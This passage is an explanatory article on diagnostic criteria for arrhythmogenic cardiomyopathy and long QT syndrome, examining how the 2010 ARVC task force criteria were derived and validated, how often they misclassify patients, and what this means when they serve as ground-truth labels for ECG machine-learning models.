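# Diagnostic criteria for inherited arrhythmia syndromes as ground truth for machine-learning models

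## The diseases, the tests and how diagnostic accuracy is measured

Arrhythmogenic cardiomyopathy and long QT syndrome are inherited heart diseases that can kill young, apparently healthy people. In both, the ventricles (the heart's two main pumping chambers) can suddenly start beating too fast to pump blood, and sudden death is sometimes the first sign. No single test is enough to diagnose either disease. Cardiologists add up findings from the electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, and from scans, family history and genetic tests. They then compare the total with criteria written by expert panels. In recent years researchers have trained computer models to recognise these diseases from the ECG alone, and they often check the models' answers against these expert diagnoses.

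### What goes wrong in the heart

In arrhythmogenic right ventricular cardiomyopathy (ARVC), scar and fat gradually replace heart muscle, mainly in the right ventricle, which pumps blood to the lungs. Most genes linked to the disease encode parts of the desmosome, a protein structure that fastens neighbouring muscle cells together. The usual explanation is that faulty desmosomes give way under mechanical stress, cells die, and scar and fat take their place. Scar conducts the electrical impulse slowly and unevenly, so an impulse can circle round it and drive the ventricle at a dangerous rate.

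Arrhythmogenic right ventricular cardiomyopathy progresses in stages, which Marcus, McKenna and colleagues (2010) described in *Diagnosis of Arrhythmogenic Right Ventricular Cardiomyopathy/Dysplasia (ARVC/D)* when they revised the international criteria. In the early "concealed" phase, people often have no symptoms and scans may look normal, so doctors have almost nothing to measure, yet sudden death is already possible, notably during exertion. Symptomatic arrhythmias and visible changes in the right ventricle come next. Late disease can spread through both ventricles and end in heart failure, when it may resemble dilated cardiomyopathy, a disease of enlarged, weak ventricles.

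The name ARVC turned out to be too narrow. Bueno-Beti and Asimaki (2021), in *Histopathological Features and Protein Markers of Arrhythmogenic Cardiomyopathy*, cite an autopsy series of classical right-sided cases in which 76% of the hearts also had changes on the left. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) has also revealed patients whose disease is mainly left-sided. Cardiologists now call the whole group arrhythmogenic cardiomyopathy (ACM). Graziano, Zorzi and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023 European Task Force Criteria for Diagnosis of Arrhythmogenic Cardiomyopathy*, explain that ACM comprises a right-sided form (still called ARVC), a left-sided form and one that involves both ventricles. Kreimer, Saguner and colleagues (2025), in *Arrhythmogenic Right Ventricular Cardiomyopathy*, put the prevalence of ARVC among adults at between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 5,000 and report that men are three times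 as likely as women to have it.

In long QT syndrome (LQTS) the heart muscle looks normal, but there is a fault in the ion channels, the pores through which potassium, sodium and calcium cross the cell membrane. After every beat, a heart cell lets potassium out to restore its resting charge. If the potassium channels pass too little current, or a sodium channel lets in too much, this recovery takes longer. A premature impulse during the delay can start torsades de pointes, a very fast, twisting ventricular rhythm. The rhythm may stop on its own, in which case the person faints, or it may turn into ventricular fibrillation and cause cardiac arrest.

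The usual estimate of how common LQTS is comes from a 2009 study by Schwartz and colleagues, who examined ECGs of 44,596 newborns. According to *Primary Electrical Heart Disease*, they found the syndrome in at least 1 infant in 2,534. They ran gene tests only on infants with a clearly prolonged QT interval, so the true figure is probably nearer 1 in 2,000.

### Carriers without disease

Most forms of both diseases follow dominant inheritance, so one altered copy of a gene can cause the disease, and each child of a carrier has a 50% chance of inheriting that copy. The share of carriers who show the disease, called its penetrance, is far below 100%. Among first-degree relatives of people with ACM, estimates range from 28% to 58%, according to *Genetics of Sudden Cardiac Death*. Age explains much of this shortfall. ARVC rarely appears before age ten, and the share of carriers who show it passes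 half only after age sixty, according to *Arrhythmogenic Right Ventricular Cardiomyopathy in Pediatric Patients*. A carrier with a normal examination at 20 may therefore still show the disease by 45.

Outside families with a known case, penetrance looks lower still. Bourfiss, van Vugt and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence and Disease Expression of Pathogenic and Likely Pathogenic Variants*, searched the gene sequences of 200,643 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They looked for variants that databases list as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, meaning that geneticists judge that they cause or probably cause disease. One person in 578 carried such a variant for ARVC, three to nine times the prevalence of the disease on Kreimer and colleagues' figures. Of the 347 carriers, four (1.2%) had a diagnosis of cardiomyopathy or heart failure, compared with 0.8% of the comparison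 group.

Those numbers probably understate the disease. The volunteers joined in middle age, so anyone who had died young was missing, and the count includes only recorded diagnoses. Of 33 carriers without a diagnosis who had heart MRI scans, five had a right ventricle large enough to meet the size thresholds in the 2010 ARVC criteria, although those criteria also require abnormal wall movement. ARVC carriers had about six times the odds of a ventricular arrhythmia. The larger analysis in *Arrhythmic Risk in Carriers of Predicted Deleterious Rare Variants* covers 469,671 UK Biobank participants over a median of 14 years. Among people with no known heart disease at the start, those with rare, probably damaging variants in ACM genes had a modestly higher rate of sudden death or malignant arrhythmia (34% higher, confidence interval 7% to 69%).

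*Clinical Genetics of Inherited Arrhythmogenic Disease in the Pediatric Population* puts the penetrance of LQTS at about 40%, with wide variation by gene, age and sex.

### What the electrocardiogram shows

A standard ECG has twelve traces, called leads, which show the heart's electrical activity from different angles. Leads V1 to V3 come from chest electrodes close to the right ventricle, so they matter most in ARVC. Each heartbeat begins with a small P wave as the upper chambers activate. The QRS complex, a sharp spike, follows as the impulse spreads through the ventricles and makes them contract. The broader T wave marks the ventricles' electrical recovery.

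ARVC disturbs both the spread of the electrical impulse and the heart's recovery after it. In most healthy adults the T waves in V2 and V3 point upwards; in ARVC those in V1 to V3 often point down. Marcus and colleagues regard this as an early and sensitive marker that is also reasonably specific, since only 4% of healthy women and 1% of healthy men over the age of 14 have it. The impulse also reaches diseased muscle late, which can stretch the end of the QRS complex or leave an epsilon wave, a small, repeatable signal between the end of the QRS complex and the start of the T wave. Graziano and colleagues point out that the epsilon wave's appearance depends on the recorder's filter and sampling settings, and that experts often disagree about whether one is present. Kreimer and colleagues rank ECG changes among the most important findings in ARVC but call their sensitivity and specificity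 low.

For LQTS the measurement that counts is the QT interval, from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. It shortens as the heart speeds up, so doctors correct it for heart rate and write the result as QTc. The commonest correction is Bazett's formula:

QTc = QT / √RR

Here RR is the time between beats in seconds. A QT of 400 milliseconds at 60 beats a minute (RR = 1) gives a QTc of 400. The same QT at 75 beats a minute (RR = 0.8) gives 447.

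No QTc value separates everyone with long QT syndrome (LQTS) from everyone without it. According to *The Long QT Syndrome*, QTc ranges from about 410 to over 600 milliseconds in carriers of LQTS variants and from about 350 to 460 in the normal population. About 12% of carriers have a QTc at or below 440, a common upper limit of normal. Some 60% of the normal population falls between 410 and 460, where a QTc reading can neither confirm nor rule out the diagnosis.

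### Why no test settles the diagnosis

Marcus and colleagues accept scar through the full thickness of the right ventricular wall, with or without fat, as definitive evidence of ARVC, whether it is found at biopsy, surgery or autopsy. This evidence is hard to obtain from a living patient. A biopsy catheter enters the ventricle through a vein and takes fragments from the inner surface, but the damage starts on the outer surface and works inwards. The damage is also patchy, so a fragment from the wrong spot looks normal. And because the outer wall can perforate, operators tend to sample the septum, the wall between the two ventricles, which the disease usually spares.

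Bueno-Beti and Asimaki describe an experiment in which Basso and colleagues took simulated biopsies from hearts outside the body. A rule based on the amount of remaining muscle and the presence of fat and fibrous tissue detected 80% of diseased hearts and correctly cleared 95% of the others. Accuracy is probably lower in living patients with early disease, because hearts studied outside the body are often badly diseased and the researchers could sample any region without danger. Operators can improve the results by mapping areas of low voltage and taking samples there. In one study, such biopsies were diagnostic in 81% of cases. Even so, biopsy is now used mainly to rule out phenocopies, which are different diseases that produce the same findings. The best example is cardiac sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that leaves characteristic clumps of cells in the tissue.

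Genetic testing does not settle the diagnosis of arrhythmogenic cardiomyopathy (ACM), because a pathogenic variant is neither necessary nor sufficient for the disease. *Genetics of Sudden Cardiac Death* reports that laboratories identify a pathogenic variant in about two-thirds of ACM cases. UK Biobank results suggest that many carriers never fall ill.

Estimates of how many LQTS patients have a negative gene test differ widely. *Clinical Genetics of Inherited Arrhythmogenic Disease in the Pediatric Population* puts the share of cases with an identifiable cause at 70–80%, but *From Molecules to Machines* cites a Mayo Clinic cohort of 2,206 patients in which fewer than 2% lacked a variant. Better laboratory methods may explain some of that difference. The rest probably comes from whom each clinic diagnoses, since a strict clinic will find variants in nearly all its patients and a more lenient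 one will not. A long QTc is also not a reliable sign of a faulty gene. In a population study by Nauffal and colleagues, discussed in *Promise and Peril of a Genotype‐First Approach to Mendelian Cardiovascular Disease*, only 3.4% of people with a QTc above 480 milliseconds had a rare, potentially causal variant.

### Counting right and wrong answers

*STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for reporting research on diagnostic tests, gives the standard definitions of the terms used in that research. The *index test* is the test under evaluation, here usually a model that reads ECGs. The *target condition* is what the test should detect. For these diseases, researchers have to specify whether that is a gene variant, visible disease or a future cardiac arrest, because a person may have the variant without ever having the other two. The *reference standard* is the best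 available method for establishing who has the target condition. It can make errors, and Bossuyt and colleagues reserve the term "gold standard" for one that makes none. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) extends the checklist to AI, with 18 new or modified items.

Suppose a model reads the ECGs of 1,000 patients, and the reference standard classifies 100 of them as having the disease.

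| | Disease, by the reference standard | No disease, by the reference standard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model positive | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Model negative | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose 1,000 people take a test, and 100 of them have the condition. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without it who test negative, here 810 of 900, or 90%. A patient who already has a result needs the predictive values instead. The positive predictive value is the chance that a positive result is right, here 80 of 170, or 47%. The negative predictive value is the chance that a negative result is right, here 810 of 830, or 98%.

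Predictive values depend heavily on how common the disease is. Among 100,000 adults, half of them women, 50 would have ARVC at a prevalence of 1 in 2,000. Even if all 50 had T-wave inversion in V1 to V3, about 2,500 healthy people would have it too, and a positive result would be correct about 2% of the time. In a clinic for families with ARVC, where the disease is more common, a positive result is far more likely to be correct. Bossuyt and colleagues add that sensitivity and specificity vary with how patients present, which tests they have already had and how the reference standard is defined.

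A model normally produces a score rather than a yes or no, and researchers choose the threshold above which a score counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more cases but also causes more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. The example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 possible pairs of one patient with the disease and one without, and the AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the patient with the disease has the higher score. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

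The AUROC depends only on how a model's scores rank patients. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every score by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged, even though a patient with near-certain disease would then appear to have a risk below 1%. They also argue that no AUROC value is high enough by itself to make a model useful, since the measure ignores how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm.

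### How a model learns from labels

A computer stores a ten-second, 12-lead ECG sampled 500 times a second as a grid of 12 by 5,000 numbers. A neural network passes these numbers through many layers of weighted sums and ends with a single number *p* between 0 and 1. The weights are random at first, so *p* means nothing. Researchers then feed in thousands of ECGs in batches, each ECG with a label *y*, which is 1 if the patient has the diagnosis and 0 if not. For each ECG the program computes a penalty, typically −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)], which is close to zero when *p* is near the label and grows steeply as *p* approaches the opposite value. The program works out which small change to each weight would lower the penalty, makes those changes and moves on to the next batch. After many rounds the researchers freeze the weights and measure accuracy on patients they kept out of the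 training.

The network is given no definition of a T wave and learns about the disease only from the labels. The value of *p* with the lowest average penalty is therefore the probability that a patient with this ECG *receives the label*, which equals the probability of disease if the labels are correct.

Researchers commonly label patients using expert criteria and treat those labels as correct. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases*, a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies), counted "accepted clinical criteria" as a valid reference standard alongside cardiac imaging and invasive angiography. But a 25-year-old man in the concealed phase of ARVC may not meet the criteria, in which case he is labelled "no disease". If a model detects faint signs of the illness and flags him, he counts as a false positive.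 If it misses him, he counts as a true negative and raises its measured specificity. The model's accuracy figure therefore measures how well it agrees with the criteria, which are sometimes wrong about who has the disease.

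## How the 2010 criteria for ARVC were built and how well they work

The first international criteria for ARVC date from 1994. Doctors counted findings of several kinds as major or minor and made the diagnosis when the total was high enough. Marcus and colleagues kept that design in 2010 but changed many of the weights, replaced subjective impressions with measurements, and added genetic results.

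### The 1994 criteria

In the 1994 criteria, a finding's weight depended on how well it distinguished ARVC from similar-looking conditions. The review *New Diagnostic Approach to Arrhythmogenic Cardiomyopathy* names two, dilated cardiomyopathy that affects both ventricles and idiopathic outflow tract tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts near the exit of the right ventricle in an otherwise normal heart.

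Concern about look-alikes made the 1994 task force cautious. Inverted T waves in V2 and V3 are typical of ARVC, but they also occur when the front of the heart is short of blood or the right ventricle is thickened, so the task force counted them only as a minor finding. Ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the ventricles, was also a minor finding, even when it came from the right side. The task force left out right bundle branch block (a delay in the electrical signal to the right ventricle) because it was too nonspecific. It also required the left ventricle to be normal or nearly so, which excluded patients with coronary disease but also patients whose ARVC had already spread there.

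The diagnosis took two major findings, one major and two minor, or four minor from different groups.

The 1994 criteria were based mainly on patients with symptoms and people who had died suddenly, so they fitted severe disease. Marcus and colleagues judged them highly specific but insensitive to early and familial cases. For example, a 30-year-old woman might have inverted T waves in V1 to V3, 1,200 ventricular extrasystoles (premature beats) in a 24-hour recording, and a brother with a clinical diagnosis of ARVC. Each was a minor finding under the 1994 criteria, which would have left her one short of a diagnosis. A 2002 proposal would have required only one such finding in people with a proven case in the immediate family, and would have lowered the extrasystole threshold to 200 a day.

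By contrast, the old criteria for scans relied on words such as "mild" and "severe", and *Arrhythmogenic right ventricular cardiomyopathy (ARVC)*, a review of MRI in the disease, reports that they led to many false positive diagnoses.

### Six categories and a counting rule

The 2010 criteria group the findings into six categories. The table simplifies the wording and leaves out some alternative measurements.

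| Category | Major finding | Minor finding |
|---|---|---|
| Structure and function | Part of the right ventricle fails to move, bulges outwards or contracts out of step, and the ventricle is clearly enlarged or weak | The same abnormal movement with milder enlargement or weakness |
| Tissue | Fewer than 60% of muscle cells left in a biopsy, with fibrous replacement | 60–75% left, with fibrous replacement |
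| Recovery (T waves) | Inverted in V1 to V3 or beyond, over age 14, without complete right bundle branch block | Inverted in V1 and V2 only, or in V4, V5 or V6; or in V1 to V4 with complete right bundle branch block |
| Spread of the impulse | Epsilon wave in V1 to V3 | Late signals on a signal-averaged ECG, or a QRS ending that lasts 55 milliseconds or more |
| Arrhythmias | Ventricular tachycardia from the right ventricle that travels upwards | The same, travelling downwards or in an unknown direction; or more than 500 extrasystoles in 24 hours |
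| Family and genes | First-degree relative who meets the criteria or has disease confirmed by pathology; or a pathogenic variant in the patient | Less certain disease in a first-degree relative, confirmed disease in a second-degree relative, or a first-degree relative's sudden death before 35 from suspected ARVC |

The diagnosis is definite with two major findings, one major and two minor, or four minor. It is borderline with one major and one minor, or three minor, and possible with one major or two minor. The findings must come from different categories, so a patient with an affected brother and a pathogenic variant counts as having only one major finding.

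Under the 2010 criteria, the woman with the affected brother has definite ARVC. Her brother's diagnosis and her T waves now both count as major findings, which is enough for the diagnosis without the minor finding from her extrasystoles. Anyone with a pathogenic variant is classified as having "possible" ARVC as soon as a laboratory reports it, even if every other test is normal.

Marcus and colleagues justified giving family history more weight by estimating that a person with an affected first-degree relative has a 1 in 2 chance of disease, compared with 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000 otherwise. But 1 in 2 is the chance of inheriting the variant, and the chance of disease is lower.

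The task force acknowledged that it had no rules for disease that mainly affects the left ventricle. The 2023 European revision was intended to add them.

### Where the cut-offs came from

To set the numerical thresholds, Marcus and colleagues used data from 108 probands, the first people diagnosed in their families. All were aged 12 or over and had recently entered a North American study funded by the National Institutes of Health. Marcus and colleagues compared their test results with those of healthy people, test by test:

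- 44 probands' MRI scans against 462 healthy people's
- 69 echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart) against 450
- 69 signal-averaged ECGs, which add up many beats to bring out faint signals, against 103
- 68 Holter recordings, made over 24 hours with a portable device, against 398

The cut-offs for the width of the outflow tract illustrate the method. This passage, through which blood leaves the right ventricle, tends to be wider in ARVC. Each possible cut-off has a sensitivity, measured in the probands, and a specificity, measured in the healthy people. For the echocardiogram, Marcus and colleagues set the major cut-off at the width with 95% specificity and the minor cut-off at the width where sensitivity and specificity were equal.

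| Measurement | Major cut-off | Sensitivity / specificity | Minor cut-off | Sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo: outflow tract, long-axis view | 32 mm | 75% / 95% | 29 mm | 87% / 87% |
| Echo: outflow tract, short-axis view | 36 mm | 62% / 95% | 32 mm | 80% / 80% |
| Echo: shrinkage of the ventricle's area in a beat | 33% or less | 55% / 95% | 40% or less | 76% / 76% |
| MRI, men: volume, or share of blood ejected | 110 ml/m², or 40% or less | 76% / 90% | 100 ml/m², or 45% or less | 79% / 85% |
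| MRI, women: the same | 100 ml/m², or 40% or less | 68% / 98% | 90 ml/m², or 45% or less | 89% / 97% |

The running text of the 2010 paper swaps the major and minor sensitivities for MRI. Everyone who meets the stricter major threshold also meets the minor one, so the minor threshold must detect at least as many patients, as it does in the paper's own table and in the rows above.

The MRI criteria accept either an abnormal ventricular volume or an abnormal ejection fraction because each measure alone detected only 31–50% of probands. Accepting either one raised detection to 68–89%.

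Some of the resulting weights look arbitrary. For women, moving from the major to the minor MRI threshold lowers specificity by one percentage point and raises sensitivity by 21, yet the minor finding counts half as much. These estimates come from a small sample. If half of the 44 scans came from women, a single patient would shift the sensitivity by about 4.5 percentage points.

Each of the three echocardiogram measurements has 95% specificity on its own, but a patient needs only one to be abnormal. On measurements alone, 5% to 15% of healthy people would qualify, depending on how often the three are abnormal in the same person. To limit these false positives, the criteria also require part of the ventricular wall to move abnormally, so the result depends heavily on how the person reading the scan judges wall movement.

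The usual practice was to call a signal-averaged ECG positive when two of its three measurements were abnormal. Marcus and colleagues found no evidence for this practice. Requiring two abnormal measurements gave a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 95%, while requiring only one gave 74% and 92%, so they chose the latter.

Marcus and colleagues left a proband out of the analysis of a test whenever his diagnosis depended on that test. Suppose a proband's only findings are an epsilon wave and an abnormal echocardiogram. Those two major findings make the diagnosis, but he would not be a case if the echocardiogram had been normal. If he were included in the analysis of echocardiography, he would therefore always count as a success for it, and a group full of such patients would make almost any test look sensitive. This exclusion is probably one reason why only 69 echocardiograms and 44 MRI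 scans remained from 108 people.

The precaution deals with the circularity, but the probands who remain tend to have more obvious disease, because they have enough other findings to qualify without the test in question. A threshold that detects 75% of them may detect far fewer people in the concealed phase.

### What the revision did to the original patients

Marcus and colleagues then applied the finished criteria to the same 108 probands, whom the study had already classified under the 1994 rules.

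| 1994 classification | Affected in 2010 | Borderline in 2010 | Unaffected in 2010 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | 71 | 2 | 0 | 73 |
| Borderline | 16 | 5 | 7 | 28 |
| Unaffected | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 88 | 9 | 11 | 108 |

The main change was among the 28 borderline cases, of whom 16 became affected, five stayed borderline and seven became unaffected. The two patients who dropped from affected to borderline did so because the imaging criteria had changed. One had an echocardiogram that now met only the minor threshold. In the other, part of the ventricular wall moved weakly on an angiogram (an X-ray film with dye), and weak movement no longer counted.

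Marcus and colleagues concluded that the revision had raised sensitivity, but this holds only if the 16 upgraded patients really had ARVC. There was no independent evidence, such as autopsy or long follow-up, to confirm that they did. Likewise, the seven downgraded patients could have been false positives under the original criteria or real cases that the revised criteria missed.

Genetic results offer a partial check on the new criteria. Nine of the 28 borderline patients carried a variant consistent with ARVC. When Marcus and colleagues ignored the genetic criterion, the new rules classified four of the nine as affected, three as borderline and two as unaffected. With the criterion included, all nine were classified as affected, as expected, since the variant itself counts as a major finding. The clinical findings alone therefore failed to classify five of the nine carriers as affected,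 and five of the 16 upgrades seem to depend on the gene result.

Testing the criteria on the same patients used to set the cut-offs was also bound to overstate their accuracy. Marcus and colleagues mention data, unpublished at the time, from two other groups of patients with known genotypes, in which sensitivity rose without loss of specificity.

### Healthy people as the comparison group

Specificity is measured in a particular group of people without the disease, and for the 2010 criteria that group was healthy. Marcus and colleagues had to assemble it from several centres, each expert in one test, because no centre had examined a large healthy group with every test. They warned that the reference values might not apply to every ethnic group or to children under 12.

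The larger difficulty is that doctors investigate ARVC in people who have fainted, have palpitations or had an odd-looking scan, and rarely in healthy people. Ventricular tachycardia is the clearest example. Hardly any healthy person has it, so it would look almost perfectly specific in a comparison with healthy people. But everyone with idiopathic outflow tract tachycardia has it, and these are the people cardiologists refer with suspected ARVC. Extrasystoles pose a similar problem because they cause the palpitations that bring people to the clinic.

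The choice of comparison group also affected how much weight findings carried. In 1994, inverted T waves were a minor criterion because other heart diseases cause them. In 2010, inversion in V1 to V3 became a major criterion because it is rare in healthy people over 14, although those other diseases cause it just as often as before.

The 2010 task force made some allowance for conditions that resemble ARVC. It kept ventricular tachycardia that travels downwards through the heart as a minor finding, because idiopathic outflow tract tachycardia typically has that pattern, and made only the upward-travelling kind major. It also continued to leave out right bundle branch block as a separate finding. But the specificities printed beside the cut-offs all refer to healthy people, and a reader can easily mistake them for the chance that the test will correctly rule out ARVC in a patient.

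### The criteria in referred patients

Several groups later applied the new MRI thresholds to patients referred for a scan. *Impact of the recent revision of arvc task force criteria for cmr* covers just under 300 such patients. The number with a major MRI finding fell from 69 under the 1994 criteria to 19 under the 2010 criteria, and the number with a minor finding fell from 172 to 12. Most of the patients who lost their finding had abnormal wall movement in part of a normal-sized ventricle, which the 2010 criteria no longer count.

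In that study, 134 patients had a complete work-up, and ten had ARVC that was proven without imaging. Four of the ten met the 2010 MRI criteria. Of the 124 patients without ARVC, 112 (90%) did not meet them. Specificity remained high in referred patients, but ten cases are too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. The low sensitivity is plausible, since early scarring can be local and leave the size of the ventricle unchanged.

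A second MRI series, *The impact of new proposed arrhythmogenic right ventricular cardiomyopathy (ARVC) criteria*, found no change in sensitivity and a slight gain in specificity. The study first excluded 217 patients whose scans showed an old heart attack, myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) or another cardiomyopathy. Even after these exclusions, only 47 of the 89 patients with an abnormal right ventricle had a final diagnosis of ARVC. The published counts do not fully add up, so the proportions are approximate.

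Individual findings performed worse in patients than in the 2010 derivation. *Arrhythmogenic Right Ventricular Cardiomyopathy in Pediatric Patients* cites a validation study in which the major criteria had sensitivities of only 17–58% and some minor criteria had specificities as low as 67%.

These studies provide little evidence about the final diagnosis, which depends on the total count across all the criteria. The doctoral thesis *Personalized medicine in arrhythmogenic right ventricular cardiomyopathy* describes the 2010 criteria as based mostly on expert opinion and not clinically validated before its own study. The thresholds came from data, but experts decided that two minor findings equal one major and that four points make a diagnosis.

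Bosman, Cadrin-Tourigny and colleagues (2020) validated the 2010 criteria in *Diagnosing arrhythmogenic right ventricular cardiomyopathy by 2010 Task Force Criteria*. They studied 407 consecutive patients referred for evaluation of ARVC, with an average age of 38. The reference standard was the consensus diagnosis of three independent clinical experts, who diagnosed ARVC in 66 patients (16%). The criteria missed seven of these patients and gave the diagnosis to ten people who the experts thought did not have ARVC.

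| | ARVC, by the experts | No ARVC, by the experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria met | 59 | 10 | 69 |
| Criteria not met | 7 | 331 | 338 |
| Total | 66 | 341 | 407 |

Bosman and colleagues report 92% for both sensitivity and specificity, but the counts in the table give 89% and 97%. The 92% must come from a slightly different calculation, possibly one that allows for tests some patients never had. Either way, the criteria did well. The most common alternative diagnosis was idiopathic outflow tract tachycardia.

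The signal-averaged ECG and several family history items did not distinguish patients with ARVC from those without. When Bosman and colleagues dropped them, false positives fell and false negatives did not rise. All 66 patients with ARVC had at least one ECG or arrhythmia finding, so Bosman and colleagues suggest using those tests first to rule the disease out. With so few cases, though, the true sensitivity of this approach could be about 95% rather than 100%.

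The result also depends on how the experts made their diagnoses. Cardiologists learn what ARVC looks like partly from the criteria, and they may hesitate to diagnose it in someone with a normal ECG. If so, this partly explains both the agreement between the experts and the criteria and the perfect sensitivity of ECG and arrhythmia findings.

### When the readings are wrong

Bosman and colleagues worked at specialist centres, but elsewhere the doctors applying the criteria may see a case of ARVC only every few years. *Diagnostic pitfalls in patients referred for arrhythmogenic right ventricular cardiomyopathy* (Sampognaro, Gaine and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 726 patients who came to Johns Hopkins for a second opinion between 2011 and 2019. Other centres had already diagnosed or suspected ARVC in all of them. The Johns Hopkins team re-read the earlier tests, usually repeated some, and ruled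 out ARVC in 365 patients (50.3%).

Of the 284 patients who arrived with a firm diagnosis, 86 (30%) had it withdrawn, and 279 (63%) of the 442 who arrived with a suspected diagnosis were found not to have the disease. Patients tend to seek a second opinion when their diagnosis is in doubt, so the misdiagnosis rate among all people diagnosed with ARVC is probably lower than 30%.

Most of these errors came from the findings being counted rather than from the counting rule. When the Johns Hopkins team scored the 365 patients themselves, only four met the 2010 criteria, and all four had cardiac sarcoidosis. In 121 of the 365, the outside reports described abnormal wall movement on MRI where the second reader saw none. In some of these patients, the movement looked abnormal because a strand of the sac around the heart held the wall in place or a sunken breastbone pressed on it. In 44 patients,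 harmless fat in the heart wall had raised suspicion of ARVC, although the 2010 criteria do not include fat on MRI. Initial readers had also reported an epsilon wave in 24 patients, and the second reader confirmed none of them.

Sampognaro and colleagues measured agreement between the first and second readings with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two readers agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.03 for wall movement on MRI, 0.11 for whether the scan met the 2010 criteria, and 0.57 for genetic variants. The MRI values are lower than they would be in general practice because they come only from patients in whom the specialists had ruled ARVC out. The two readings presumably agreed more often in the 361 confirmed cases.

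Because of these mistakes, 33 of the 365 patients had an implanted defibrillator that the specialists judged unnecessary. Nine of the 33 received inappropriate shocks and none received an appropriate one. Nine had other complications, including two tears of a blood vessel or the heart that required open-chest surgery. Another 20 patients were about to get a device or had been advised to get one.

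Diagnostic errors can also spread through families. Eight of the 365 were first examined because of a relative whose diagnosis was probably wrong. Under the 2010 rules, a mistaken diagnosis gives each of the patient's parents, siblings and children a major finding, and so "possible" ARVC, before anyone has examined them.

In training data, a label that a specialist team assigned by re-reading the tests is not equivalent to a diagnosis copied from a hospital record, even when both nominally follow the 2010 criteria.

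### Patients who meet the criteria and have something else

The Johns Hopkins figures suggest that the criteria are seldom wrong when applied carefully. A Dutch study by Hoogendoorn, Bosman and colleagues (2025), *Different underlying aetiologies in patients presenting with ventricular tachycardia fulfilling task force*, is less reassuring. They searched a national registry for patients who met the criteria for definite ARVC, had had a sustained ventricular tachycardia (or a cardiac arrest, or treatment from a defibrillator) and had taken a gene test. Of the 159 patients they found, the test had revealed a pathogenic or likely pathogenic variant in 122 and none in 37.

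A panel of senior investigators from the participating centres then reviewed everything known about the 37 patients without a variant. It judged that 17 of them (46%) had strong evidence of another disease, such as cardiac sarcoidosis, myocarditis, damage from blocked coronary arteries or a cardiomyopathy caused by a different gene. With so few patients, the margin of error is wide, roughly 31% to 62%.

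The ECG findings that the criteria count did not distinguish the groups. T waves were inverted in V1 to V3 in 67% of the patients with a variant and 55% of those without, and the end of the QRS complex was prolonged in 45% and 49%. Neither difference was statistically significant. An ECG pattern outside the criteria did better. Eight of the 37 had either slow conduction from the atria to the ventricles or a large late wave in V1 to V3, and the panel assigned all eight to another disease. However, the panel had all the clinical data, presumably including these ECGs, which weakens this evidence for the pattern.

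The panel's verdicts are uncertain. Hoogendoorn and colleagues worked from existing records and could not establish a definite alternative diagnosis. The panel thought more tests would have helped in six of the 17 patients, and four of the 17 had died. The panel also counted some features as evidence against ARVC, including older age at first presentation, scarring of the wall between the ventricles, heart failure and a poor outcome. A patient with unusually severe ARVC and no known variant could have all of these.

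### Why one study finds good accuracy and the other poor specificity

Hoogendoorn and colleagues write that the criteria are highly sensitive but lack specificity, whereas Bosman and colleagues found a specificity above 90%. These findings conflict less than they appear to because the studies counted different people.

Bosman and colleagues' specificity rests on 341 referred patients without ARVC. Many patients referred to such clinics have little wrong with their hearts, and ARVC is easy to rule out in them. In the Johns Hopkins series, for example, 170 of the 365 patients without ARVC had an arrhythmia without underlying disease, 70 had no abnormality and 64 had fainted or nearly fainted for reasons outside the heart. Four of the 365 met the criteria, which makes the specificity about 99%, but all four were among the roughly 22 patients with cardiac sarcoidosis. Specificity in patients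 with sarcoidosis was therefore about 82%, which the overall figure barely reflects because sarcoidosis is uncommon. Several investigators worked on both the Johns Hopkins series and the Bosman study, so the two are not fully independent.

Hoogendoorn and colleagues included only patients who already met the criteria, so their study has no true negatives and specificity cannot be calculated from it. In their Dutch registry, 17 of 159 positives (11%) were probably wrong, similar to the 10 of 69 (14%) that Bosman and colleagues found to be wrong. The true number in the registry may be higher, because the panel reviewed only those carriers whose ECG had the unusual pattern. Excluding the 122 carriers raises the rate to 46%.

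Requiring sustained ventricular tachycardia made the Dutch test even harder, because it excluded healthy relatives and people with palpitations and left patients with various serious heart diseases. A patient with sarcoidosis and ventricular tachycardia from the right ventricle already has an arrhythmia finding. If sarcoidosis has also scarred and enlarged the ventricle, he can have a major imaging finding too, and inverted T waves can then be enough for him to meet the ARVC criteria.

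The Dutch panel also had more information than the criteria use at the first visit. Most of the patients had been followed for years (median about 12), so the panel could consider conduction block or heart failure that appeared long after the diagnosis. Based on the panel's verdicts, a patient with sustained ventricular tachycardia, definite ARVC by the 2010 criteria and a negative gene test has a 20 in 37 chance (about 54%) of really having ARVC.

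## What the 2023 European criteria changed

The 2023 European criteria add rules for left-sided arrhythmogenic cardiomyopathy (ACM) that the 2010 criteria lacked. They also change some people's diagnoses. Some who had a definite diagnosis under the 2010 criteria no longer have one, and others have gone from a possible diagnosis to a definite one.

### From Padua to a European vote

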